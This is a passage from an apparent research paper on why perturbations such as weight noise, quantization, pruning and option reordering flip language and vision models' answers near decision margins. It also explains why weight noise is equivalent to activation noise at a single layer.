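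An excess can also have causes unrelated to the question, such as noise that raises one letter's score or a perturbation that is too destructive. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, the margin predicted which inputs would flip in well-behaved 8-bit conversions, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for the image classifiers ResNet-50 and DeiT. Conversions that flipped a large share of the inputs also changed confident decisions. Swaps at wide gaps count as evidence of fragile representations only if they recur on the same questions under unrelated perturbations that leave most other rankings intact.

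The existing candidates do not meet this standard. The quantized judge in *The Vulnerability Window* that changed its answers far from a tie seems to have partly lost its preferences. Hu and colleagues found that late-layer changes predicted which rewrites of a question would fail even when the original margin was identical. This is evidence that the gap does not fully explain the response, but the comparison is between rewrites of one question and does not show which questions are fragile.

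### From weights, prompts and images to activations

The results on noisy weights apply best to noisy activations, because for one layer and one token position, noise in the weights has the same effect as Gaussian noise in the activations. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into Wx. Adding a matrix N of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* to W gives Wx + Nx, and each coordinate of Nx is Gaussian with standard deviation s · ||x||.

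The equivalence is weaker for a whole model. Weight noise disturbs every layer at once, and each noisy copy of the model applies the same N to every question. Inputs that point in similar directions then receive similar errors, which could create a preference for one letter throughout a test. Fresh activation noise on every run would not correlate the errors across questions. The margin should still matter for activation edits, but the correlation of 0.15 may not hold, especially if the edits are much milder. The comparison with pruning and quantization is weaker still, because their errors depend on the weights.

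Reordering the options is a less reliable test for fragile representations because it changes the prompt and the letter beside each option, while an edit to the last hidden state changes neither. A model's answer could change with the layout of the question and still withstand noise, so the shared instability in the video study may have more to do with how models process lists.

The image study measured hidden states directly, so the geometry of the boundary planes applies to its results. But altered images move those states in realistic directions, so a random activation edit of the same length may reorder the options at a very different rate.
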